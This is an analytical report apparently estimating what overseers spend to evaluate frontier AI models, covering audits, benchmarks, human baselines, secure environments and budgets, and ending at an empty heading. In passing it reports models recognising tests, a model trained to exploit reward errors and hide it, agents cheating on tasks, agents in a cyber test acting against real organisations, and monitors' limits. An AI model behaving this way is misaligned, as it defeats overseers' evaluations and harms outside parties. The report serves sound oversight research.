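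Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect that belief. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the measured rate of test awareness or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations they tried. The method also missed cases. On a blackmail test, it measured less awareness than the model had expressed in writing, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. The rates are therefore better for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model suspects it is being tested.

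Anthropic now publishes such measurements for new models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected the model's recognition that it was being tested to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the system card contains little information about whether the recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, an overseer knows that the test scores are doubtful but not how to correct them.

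AI agents can also carry out an entire audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to exploit errors in its reward system and to hide this. According to the technology site Noqta, agents with a natural language autoencoder identified the hidden motive 12–15% of the time, compared with under 3% without one. An overseer relying on a single audit would therefore still miss the motive 85–88% of the time.

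Human auditors are also expensive. At $120 an hour, staff time for the first round of Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game would cost $19,200, many times the cost of training an activation oracle.

### Cheap methods often do as well

Some of the strongest alternatives to interpretability need no access to a model's internals. To draw out a secret that a model is keeping, an evaluator can cheaply write the start of a user's message, such as "The secret is", and let the model continue it. Activation oracles matched or beat the best such method on only two of three secret-keeping tasks. An evaluator can also ask a model afterwards whether it recognised a test, but the answer depends on the model's honesty, and the question may prompt a suspicion that the model did not have earlier.

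Among methods that use a model's internals, those that need more resources do not always work better. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not reliably help the auditing agent in any configuration. When the agent could search the pre-training data, which contained documents about the errors the model was exploiting, a plain text search worked well and the natural language autoencoder added nothing. Training a model only to reproduce the words before an activation often prepared it to answer questions about activations as well as the autoencoder did, with less compute. McDougall and colleagues still list finding practical tasks on which to compare SAEs with simple baselines as an open problem.

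Most of these comparisons use short conversations, but overseers worry most about long agent runs. Henry quotes a December 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long reasoning.

The best argument for the expensive methods is that cheap ones usually require the evaluator to know what to look for. Nobody would have thought to build a probe for a model's belief that an English-speaking user is secretly Russian. It therefore makes sense to use probes and follow-up questions on every transcript, and natural language autoencoders and circuit tracing only on the few that remain puzzling.

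### Inventing a method, applying it and borrowing it

What an overseer would have to spend depends on how much of the work others have already done.

| Work | Example | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing or scaling up a method | SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet | up to 17 person-years, plus undisclosed compute |
| Applying it to every layer | Gemma Scope | 15% of Gemma 2 9B's training compute |
| Applying it to one layer | one Gemma Scope SAE | 0.04% of Gemma 2 9B's training compute |
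| Applying it to one layer | natural language autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B | $1,440 for reinforcement learning |
| Using a finished tool | explaining 50 tokens from each of 355 runs | $350 |

The figure in the first row is probably too high because it assumes that all 26 contributors to *Scaling Monosemanticity* worked full-time for the eight months after Anthropic's earlier study of a tiny model. At $120 an hour, 17 person-years cost about $4 million. A whole research programme costs more because it includes ideas that fail. Anthropic says its team did not know at first whether SAEs would work, and built infrastructure for larger experiments as its confidence grew. An overseer that wants to invent methods at the frontier needs to run such experiments, and their cost should be compared with what a developer spends on research compute.

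Applying a published method to one new model costs far less, and an overseer can often avoid even that cost because tools built for one model tend to work on fine-tuned versions of it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalisers built for four open models, without changing them, to twelve versions trained to conceal a word. The verbalisers' descriptions named the word at 14–27% of positions. A model with new pre-training would probably need new tools.

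The cheapest option is to use tools the developer has already built, if the developer allows it, but Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators often see only a model's outputs. The developer's choices in building those tools can also limit what an overseer finds. In the audit of the altered Haiku 3.5, an autoencoder trained just before the middle of the network revealed the hidden motive, while one trained two-thirds of the way through showed individual biases but never the motive behind them. An overseer given only the second autoencoder could use it exactly as instructed and still miss the motive. The overseer could reduce that risk by training another autoencoder at a different layer, or by first testing the borrowed one on a model in which the overseer had planted a secret.

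## Staff, outside experts and secure test environments

In many evaluations, people's time costs more than computing time, and it also determines how soon the results are ready.

### One evaluation from start to finish

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the staff work involved in its time-horizon evaluation. Staff first get access to the model. For an unreleased model, they set up access controls and debug whatever is new in the developer's interface. For an open-weight model, they look for a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps no data, because METR's tasks are private. They then try the model on a small development set of tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it, and fix failures unrelated to its ability. The development tasks are separate from the main test because tuning the scaffold on the test would inflate the score.

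Staff then run the full test, with six runs per task and about 1,000 runs in all. This should take about a day, but staff have to restart some runs when the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to be faulty. Afterwards they check whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated. They flag suspicious runs by hand and with language models and keyword searches, and several people review the flagged runs and settle any changes to the scores. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

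At $10 a run, the average for AISI's cyber tasks, 1,000 runs would cost $10,000. Three people working full-time on the evaluation for two weeks would cost $28,800 at $120 an hour, though the team size is a guess. METR may not have to pay for the tokens, since it says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all provided it with access and tokens.

More chips would not speed up the debugging or the review. METR says it has limited capacity and skips some releases. As of May 2026, it had not published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

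Compute is a bigger expense for evaluators who run longer tasks or pay for their own tokens. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that compute was making larger security benchmarks too expensive to build. METR's 1,000 runs would cost $168,000 at $168 each, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. That is nearly six times the cost of the three people.

### Writing tasks and timing people on them

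Someone has to write the tasks before an evaluation can start. Measuring a time horizon also requires a human baseline, which is a measurement of how long each task takes a person. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish as fast as they can. It uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length.

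METR pays people at least $50 an hour to provide human baselines for its tasks. Lee (2026) calculates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that a single baseline for a 160-hour task would therefore cost at least $8,000. RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research tasks, relied on 71 attempts by experts. At eight hours each, those attempts would total 568 hours and cost $28,400 at the minimum rate. The chips for an AI to attempt all seven tasks once cost at most $840.

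A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), gives a much higher estimate for longer tasks. Two baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost over a million dollars. At $50 an hour, the same time would cost only $160,000. The million-dollar figure works out to more than $300 an hour, presumably because specialists charge more than the minimum and some attempts fail. The estimate leaves out the work of writing the tasks.

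METR has kept these costs down by timing people on only some of its tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1*, the version of the test it released in January 2026, has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR measured human times for five of them, and the other 26 have estimated times. One of the original study's main authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the team did as little work as it could while still getting a robust result, because writing tasks and setting baselines were "both super expensive".

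ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much this thin data matters. The rate of progress was robust, with doubling times changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less so. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An overseer can therefore estimate how fast AI is improving with few baselines, but needs more to decide whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

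Measuring high reliability requires far more tasks. The METR note estimates that measuring a time horizon at 99% success would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of task lengths, with almost none of them faulty. The rule of three also gives 300 runs, but here each run would need its own task. Two baselines for each of 300 tasks of 32 hours would take 19,200 hours and cost about $1 million at METR's minimum rate or $6 million at the higher one.

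### Tests that wear out

An evaluator can't spread these costs over many models, because models soon master the tests and the evaluator has to write harder ones. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only five of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people 16 hours or more, and METR stopped giving precise estimates above that length.

With so few hard tasks, each one has a large effect on the result. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Adding long tasks reduces this uncertainty. When METR increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, the upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. In the same update, METR added 73 tasks, revised 53 and removed 15, often because the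 instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the new version was also nearly saturated within about a month.

METR's November 2026 update extends the test again, adding more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

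Cybersecurity tests become obsolete in the same way. AISI began by adapting public hacking puzzles, but these were too simple and seldom included anyone watching for intruders. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes the practice networks, or cyber ranges, that AISI built instead. These have several operating systems, a realistic layout and defensive software. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models beat it straight away.

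If five people (again a guess) spent those five months on it full-time, their work cost about $500,000 at $120 an hour, 250 times the $2,000 for GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs. AISI may still get more use out of the network, for example by correcting the configuration error and adding a security team to defend it.

A test can also need expensive materials. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal's team would have to buy information about such flaws in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Each flaw would cost $50,000 to $100,000, so twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. The flaws would not stay useful for long, because a flaw stops being secret once someone reports it and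 the software's maker fixes it.

One AI company dismissed Canal's concern and suggested letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet. That would save the purchase price, but the evaluator would be running an attack tool against other people's systems.

The METR researcher who estimated the million-dollar baselines worries even more about time, because models may master a benchmark before its makers finish it. The researcher expects that, at the current rate of progress, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous abilities by mid-2027. Anthropic has already had to rely on its staff's opinions. After Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the company's tests for one level of research ability, Anthropic asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully replace a junior remote colleague, and they said no. Such a survey costs almost nothing, but an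 overseer has little reason to accept a developer's staff as judges of their own company's model.

### Trials with and without AI

A benchmark measures what a model can do alone. To find out how much it helps a person, researchers run an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with AI and others attempt it without. A standard formula gives the number of people needed:

people per group ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

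Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI, and the constant gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If AI raises the success rate from 10% to 20%, each group needs about 200 people. Paying 400 people $50 an hour for a 40-hour week would cost $800,000, not including laboratory space and supervision. A rise from 10% to 40% would require only about 30 people per group. Small trials can detect a large effect, but they can easily miss a smaller one that would still worry an overseer.

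These studies are also slow. A recent trial of AI help with biological weapons development took months. Repeating such a trial for every release would be impractical, so an overseer would have to infer a new model's effect from trials of older models.

Trials get harder to run as people come to depend on AI. In METR's first trial, early-2025 models slowed experienced software developers down. In the follow-up, newer models sped developers up, but METR no longer trusts the method. Some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they did not want to work without it, so the results probably understate the benefit. Many developers also now run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on one task hard to define. METR is looking at alternatives, such as analysing records of developers' work with coding agents.

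The table puts the examples side by side. The team sizes, the number of flaws and the design of the trial are assumptions.

| Work | Calculation | Approximate cost | Share of a $500 million final training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens for a time-horizon evaluation | 1,000 runs × $10 | $10,000 | 0.002% |
| Staff for the same evaluation | 3 people × 80 hours × $120 | $28,800 | 0.006% |
| Baselines for RE-Bench | 71 attempts × 8 hours × $50 | $28,400 | 0.006% |
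| Baselines for 50 tasks of 32 hours | 3,200 hours × $50 to $300 or more | $160,000 to over $1 million | 0.03% to over 0.2% |
| A practice network | 5 people × 5 months | $500,000 | 0.1% |
| A trial with and without AI | 400 people × 40 hours × $50 | $800,000 | 0.2% |
| Unpublished software flaws | 20 × $50,000 to $100,000 | $1–2 million | 0.2–0.4% |

The costs in the first two rows recur with every model. The other rows cover work that an evaluator can use on several models, which lowers the cost per model by an amount that depends on how long the test stays useful.

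### Secure places to run tests

An agent that can attack a practice network can also attack a real one, so evaluators need somewhere safe to run it. Secure test environments became a larger expense in 2026. In early August, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations until it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring runs live, and reconsidered how it designs the tests and their environments.

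The work occupied several AISI teams and drew on the government's own specialists at the National Cyber Security Centre. On October 1, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most evaluations could resume, though some of the security work was still to be done. The pause had lasted about two months. AISI had earlier estimated that the cyber time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, and at that rate it would have grown by about a third during the pause.

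AISI has not had to buy much computing for any of this, but live monitoring can require a lot of staff. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes 8,760 hours a year, which costs about $1 million at $120 an hour. Software can do much of the monitoring, as long as someone is available to stop a run. Tighter internet controls can also make a test less realistic. AISI had given its agents internet access because real attackers have it, and without it a model may score lower than it would if an attacker were using it.

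Security demands are rising elsewhere too. In October 2026, US agencies led by the National Security Agency and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published guidance on securing test environments. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the government's most detailed guidance on the subject. It is voluntary and addresses developers, but outside evaluators running the same models face the same security risks. Much of the cost of a secure environment is the same whether an organisation tests two models a year or twenty, so small evaluators would find such standards hardest to meet.

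### Competing for the same people

Evaluators hire from the same small pool of researchers and engineers as developers, but their teams have been much smaller. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* says the institute had two dozen researchers a few months after its launch in November 2023. Gemini Ultra, from about the same time, had 941 listed contributors, though probably not all were full-time. Both numbers are now old. METR said in early 2026 that it was investing heavily in hiring, and its November update on research abilities, by Kinniment and colleagues, has eleven contributors.

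Pay is part of the difficulty. Cottier and colleagues estimated staff costs for four older models with and without equity, and their figures imply that equity made up 40–50% of research staff's pay. A government institute or a non-profit such as METR has no shares to offer, so even if it matched a developer's salaries, it would offer only a little over half of the total pay. The gap is probably wider now for anyone who joined a leading company before its value rose sharply.

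An overseer can hire experts for a few weeks, as METR does for its baselines, but longer tasks make this harder too. Lee doubts that METR could find experienced programmers for tasks lasting several weeks, since many would have to quit their jobs.

### How much of the work AI can do

Evaluators already use AI for much of the routine work. Language models grade answers and flag suspected cheating, and AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool that it says helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide what to examine closely. Such tools could greatly reduce the cost of reviewing runs. If reading one run takes half an hour, reading 1,000 takes 500 hours and costs $60,000 at $120 an hour. If software flags one run in ten and two people read each flagged run, the cost falls to $12,000.

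The saving depends on the software catching the runs that matter. In METR's experiments, the rate at which a monitoring model detected an agent secretly pursuing a second task depended on the strength of both models. An overseer may therefore need a monitor about as capable as the model being tested. For the newest models, the only monitors that capable may come from the same developer.

AI could also replace some human baselines. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* mentions calibrating AI models to judge how long a task would take a person. Calibration would still require timing people on enough tasks, and there is least data for checking the models' estimates on the longest tasks, where human baselines cost the most.

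Designing a good test remains harder to automate. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score the results. Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, writes that METR staff did not consider any of the designs useful. But the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, were "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. A design can presumably meet a minimum standard and still not be worth running. If the trend continues, AI may soon take over much of this work, and the five months a practice network takes could shrink considerably.

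Cheap automatic grading has a drawback that better models will not fix. If a program can grade a task, developers can use that task for reinforcement learning, and they train heavily on such tasks. The METR note argues that such a test will overstate a model's real-world performance unless the test is more realistic than the developers' training tasks, which is hard to achieve. METR has also found that agents do much worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Judging work as a whole still requires people, at least in fields without clear right answers. In the November update, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

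People also have to negotiate with the developer. For its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR had to agree with the company on what it could publish. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could say that Anthropic had removed information and whether the findings depended on it. METR's staff then wrote a table describing which important evidence they could and could not discuss, though some of the removals were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. An AI system could draft such a table, but someone at METR still has to decide whether the conclusions are justified without the missing evidence and be willing to publish them under METR's name.

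## Overseers' budgets and access compared with developers' resources

AISI has one of the few public budgets for testing frontier models. In its 2025–26 annual report, DSIT (2026), the government department that runs the institute, commits £240 million to AISI over the four years from April 2026. That averages £60 million a year, or about $80 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. By the time of the report, AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models.

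In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not say how many years the money covers. It would raise AISI's yearly budget to $121 million if spread over the same four years, or to $242 million for a single year if AISI spent it all in that year. City AM's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports that the package also includes £40 million, separate from AISI's money, for a new unit to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls.

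The American testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, is much smaller. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in early 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *NIST Secures $55 Million for AI Standards and Safety Research* (Almeida, 2026) puts its funding for fiscal year 2026 at $10 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write the centre into law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes a "tiny" division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

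Comparable figures for the EU AI Office and the independent evaluators METR and Apollo Research are harder to find. The AI Office's legal powers may matter more than its budget, because the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself and request access to them. As a rough guide, an independent evaluator with 50 people at $120 an hour would cost $12 million a year.

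| Overseer | Yearly budget | Share of final training runs ($500 million, OpenAI 2024) | Share of research compute ($5 billion, OpenAI 2024) | Share of total spending ($9.7 billion, Anthropic 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, four-year settlement | $80 million | 16% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| AISI, with the new money spread over four years | $121 million | 24% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| CAISSI, fiscal 2026 | $10 million | 2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
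| CAISSI, Obernolte's figure | $100 million | 20% | 2% | 1% |
| Independent evaluator with 50 staff (assumed) | $12 million | 2.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The developer spending figures used for comparison are yearly totals, like the budgets, but developers now spend much more than those figures. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's operating costs ran at about $46 billion a year. AISI's $80 million budget is 0.17% of that.

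DSIT gives no figure for AISI's own computing. If the institute spent half of its $80 million on chips at $2 an hour, it would get 20 million chip-hours, enough to run about 2,300 chips for a year. The $800 million training run in the earlier example used 20 times as many chip-hours.

AISI is therefore far from resource parity, meaning about as much compute and as many staff as the developer it oversees. Whether it needs parity depends on how much a thorough evaluation costs.

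### The cost of evaluating one model

The budget below uses the unit costs from earlier sections to estimate the cost of three levels of evaluation for a model whose final training run cost $500 million. A basic check covers question-and-answer tests and short agent tests. An extended evaluation adds long agent tasks, many repeated runs and supervised fine-tuning. A deep evaluation adds reinforcement learning to bring out the model's full abilities, new interpretability work, and tests in which the model trains other models. The numbers of tasks, runs and staff are assumptions.

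| Depth | Item | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Static benchmarks at $600 each | 5 benchmarks: $3,000 | 20 benchmarks: $12,000 |
| Basic | Short agent tests | Holistic Agent Leaderboard: $4,400 | The same plus AISI's cyber challenges: $8,000 |
| Basic | Staff for two weeks | 3 people: $28,800 | 6 people: $57,600 |
| Extended | Long agent tasks | 30 tasks × 3 runs × $251: $22,600 | 100 tasks × 8 runs × $2,600: $2.1 million |
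| Extended | Runs to rule out rare failures, at $168 each | 300 runs: $50,000 | 30,000 runs: $5 million |
| Extended | Supervised fine-tuning on three skills, testing ten versions for each | One pass through the examples: $118,000 | Ten passes: $207,000 |
| Extended | Staff | 5 people for 4 weeks: $96,000 | 10 people for 12 weeks: $576,000 |
| Deep | Reinforcement learning | 10 billion tokens on each of three skills: $4.8 million | 1 trillion tokens on many skills: $156 million |
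| Deep | New interpretability work | 17 person-years, one layer: $4.3 million | 17 person-years, every layer: $79 million |
| Deep | Tests in which the AI trains models | TasteVal: $13,500 | TasteVal with 1,000 times the chip time: $4.8 million |
| Deep | Other staff | 10 people for 3 months: $600,000 | 30 people for 6 months: $3.6 million |

The interpretability estimates assume that the shares of training compute measured for Gemma Scope, 0.04% for one layer and 15% for the whole project, also hold for a frontier model. The total for each depth includes the cheaper depths. Research compute is assumed to be ten times the compute of the final training run, which was the ratio at OpenAI in 2024.

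| Depth | Total per model | Share of a $500 million final training run | Share of $5 billion in research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $36,000–$78,000 | 0.007–0.016% | 0.0007–0.0016% |
| Extended | $320,000–$8 million | 0.06–1.6% | 0.006–0.16% |
| Deep | $10 million–$251 million | 2–50% | 0.2–5% |

A few choices account for most of the gap between the low and high estimates. The 30,000 runs make up nearly two-thirds of the high estimate for an extended evaluation, which falls to $2.9 million without them. In the high estimate for a deep evaluation, the trillion tokens of reinforcement learning cost $156 million, and interpretability on every layer accounts for most of a further $79 million. With both at their low estimates, the total drops from $251 million to about $25 million, or 5% of the cost of the final training run.

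An overseer can therefore set a rough budget in advance. It needs the 30,000 runs only to show that a failure is rarer than one in 10,000, and the trillion tokens only to match an attacker with a state's resources.

### Testing while the model is still in training

These totals cover one version of a model, usually one about to go on sale. Some evaluators think testing at that point is too late. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argued in a post quoted by Axios that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad goals could do harm during training or in the company's own tests. An outside check just before release could not have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

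Testing earlier means testing more versions of a model. Four additional basic checks during training would cost between $145,000 and $310,000, or at most 0.06% of the cost of the final training run. Four additional extended evaluations would cost between $1.3 million and $32 million, or up to 6.4%. Four additional deep evaluations would cost $1 billion at the high estimate, twice as much as the training run.

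Pausing training for an evaluation could cost more than the evaluation itself. A cluster of 100,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour costs $4.8 million a day. If a developer stopped training for five days while outsiders ran their tests, the idle chips would cost $24 million, three times the high estimate for an extended evaluation. The developer could instead use the chips for other work or keep training, but a model still in training may gain a dangerous ability before the results arrive.

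Early versions of a model are harder to test. Before post-training, a model may fail an agent task because it cannot follow instructions, even if it has the relevant knowledge. A low score at that stage is weak evidence of safety unless the evaluator fine-tunes the model first. The evaluator can still use basic checks to detect when an ability starts to grow quickly, and then look more closely.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing would help but would not solve the underlying problem that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than the people building it. Early tests need a secure environment as much as later ones, and perhaps more, because the developer knows less about what the model can do.

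### A year of evaluations

An overseer also has to test models from more than one developer. Suppose three leading developers each release five models a year, and the overseer runs a basic check on five versions of each model, including the final one. It runs an extended evaluation on every release but a deep evaluation on only one model per developer.

| Work in one year | Number | Low estimate | High estimate |
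|---|---|---|---|
| Basic checks | 75 | $2.7 million | $5.8 million |
| Extending the evaluation of every release | 15 | $4.3 million | $119 million |
| Deepening the evaluation of one model per developer | 3 | $29 million | $730 million |
| New tests and live monitoring | | $5 million | $8 million |
| Total | | $41 million | $863 million |
| Share of final training runs ($1.5 billion) | | 2.8% | 58% |
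| Share of research compute ($15 billion) | | 0.3% | 5.8% |

The last two rows use OpenAI's 2024 spending as the estimate for each of the three developers. Current spending is probably higher, so the true shares are probably lower. New tests and monitoring include four practice networks, two sets of human baselines, one trial comparing people working with and without AI, twenty unpublished software flaws, and one person on duty at all hours.

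AISI's $80 million would pay for this programme almost twice over at the low estimates, but for less than a tenth of it at the high ones. CAISI's $10 million would cover the basic and extended work at the low estimates, leaving $3 million towards the $5 million needed for tests and monitoring. With the $100 million a year that Obernolte suggests, CAISI could afford the whole programme at the low estimates and spend more on the models that looked most worrying.

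The programme would also need a staff closer in size to AISI's than to a developer's. It would occupy an estimated 80 to 160 people, including those who build the practice networks. AISI has just over 100 technical staff, but it also does research unrelated to particular releases.

An overseer may need to check more than three developers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published frontier safety policies. Giving the other nine the same number of basic checks would add $8 million to $17 million a year to the cost. In its first year, AISI limited its testing to models likely to match or exceed the best existing ones. That saves money, but it works only if an overseer can tell from outside which models those will be.

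The number of deep evaluations matters far more. Evaluating each of the 75 versions this way would cost the overseer between $750 million and $19 billion. At the upper end, testing would cost more than the three developers' research compute combined.

### How access changes the bill

All these figures assume that the overseer has access to the model. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match each to a standard in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they follow the AI Act. The last column of the table connects the levels to the worked budget.

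| Level | What the evaluator gets | Standard in the EU Code | When it might be suitable | Work it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | The model's outputs and minimal information | "best practice" | Minor updates and low-risk models | Benchmarks, agent tests, repeated runs |
| AL2, grey-box | Some internals, such as activations or token probabilities, and substantial information | "the state of the art" | Releases with significant jumps in ability | Linear probes, cheaper measurement of rare answers |
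| AL3, white-box | Full access, including fine-tuning, and comprehensive information | "more innovative" | Step-changes in ability, or releases that depend on the results | Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, new interpretability tools |

The Code requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to the model, appropriate information and enough time, but does not define "appropriate". A developer could therefore argue that black-box access is enough even if an overseer asks for much more. Charnock and colleagues matched access levels to the standards using their own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change.

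Some inexpensive work needs the deepest access. Supervised fine-tuning on three skills costs at most $207,000 in the worked budget, which even a small evaluator might afford, but it requires white-box access, so the developer's permission is a bigger obstacle than the price. Running 30,000 agent tests costs $5 million but requires only black-box access.

An evaluator with better access can spend less. An evaluator who can see the token probabilities can calculate the chance of one exact forbidden answer in a single pass, instead of sampling 30,000 answers. A developer can provide a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse requests, so the evaluator does not have to pay to remove refusals. The developer's internal test results can show where to look for weaknesses and which tests to skip.

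Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator with grey-box access may work out details of the model's design from its token probabilities, and one with a helpful-only model could misuse it. Charnock and colleagues think companies can reduce these risks with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms, as other industries do. Setting these up takes the developer's staff time, so deeper access moves some of the cost from the overseer to the developer.

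Of the limits overseers face, short testing time is the one that more money does least to fix. Charnock and colleagues found evaluation windows ranging from no access before release to more than 20 business days. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, while METR's time-horizon evaluation alone takes at least one to two weeks. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that their windows had shrunk from weeks to days.

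At the high estimate, an extended evaluation takes ten people twelve weeks. To finish in one week, an evaluator would need 120 people, about as many as AISI's whole technical staff, and adding people would not speed up some of the work. Finishing the 30,000 runs in five days would require running more than 4,000 at a time.

Rate limits can make even ordinary tests too slow. According to Axios, outside testers often share a single connection to the model that caps their use. At a hypothetical cap of two million tokens a minute, AISI's cyber challenges, which can use up to 17.8 billion tokens, would take about six days if one evaluator had the whole connection and nearly 25 days if four shared it equally. Most runs stop before they reach their token limit, so the real times would be shorter, but an evaluator with a five-day window would still have to drop tasks or repeats. More money would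 not help, because the developer decides how fast the evaluator can use the model.

An evaluator without access before release has to test the public version. Its safeguards may hide what the model can do, and its rate limits may allow too few runs for a reliable result. The findings also arrive after the model is in use.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. It cites a Politico report that in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. Its budget did not change during that time, but it could not count on having new models to evaluate.

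### When developers supply the compute and tools

Developers could remove much of the cost by providing free tokens, as several already do for METR. In the high estimate for an extended evaluation, this would reduce the overseer's bill from $8 million to about $0.8 million, mainly for staff and fine-tuning.

Such gifts can be large. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered a new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in model credits, twice the £100 million the government is spending on it. The laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats, so it is not an overseer. But at current prices, the same credits would pay to run about 37 models through the long tasks and repeated runs in the high estimate. The credits would cost the companies less than their face value. If list prices were six and a half times the running cost, as in DeepSeek's theoretical figures, providing £200 million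 in credits would cost about £31 million.

Evaluators risk becoming dependent on the companies they test. Chan told Axios that because developers give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side", and attributes the short windows and limited connections to that dependence. An evaluator that relies on free tokens also depends on developers for its budget. It might still publish a harsh finding, but it would risk both its access and its funding.

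Evaluators who work inside an AI company can use more of its resources, but it is harder for them to be independent. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which the British prime minister proposed that independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", should check how developers manage risks. Embedded experts could use the developer's own chips and interpretability tools, and could test a model during training without it leaving the company. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes the same trade-off for auditors, since in-house auditors create less of a security risk than fully external ones but their independence is more open to question.

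A developer could pay a fee to a public body, which would buy compute and hire evaluators. The developer would then supply the resources without choosing who gets them. If three developers split the cost of the yearly programme equally, each would pay $14 million at the low estimates, or 0.3% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute. Cloud companies could provide some of the chips, but running a closed model on them would require the developer to share its parameters.

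Public money does not guarantee independence either. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials at CAISSI, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A government that wants its companies to outcompete their rivals may be as reluctant as those companies to see a bad evaluation result.

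### The case for resource parity

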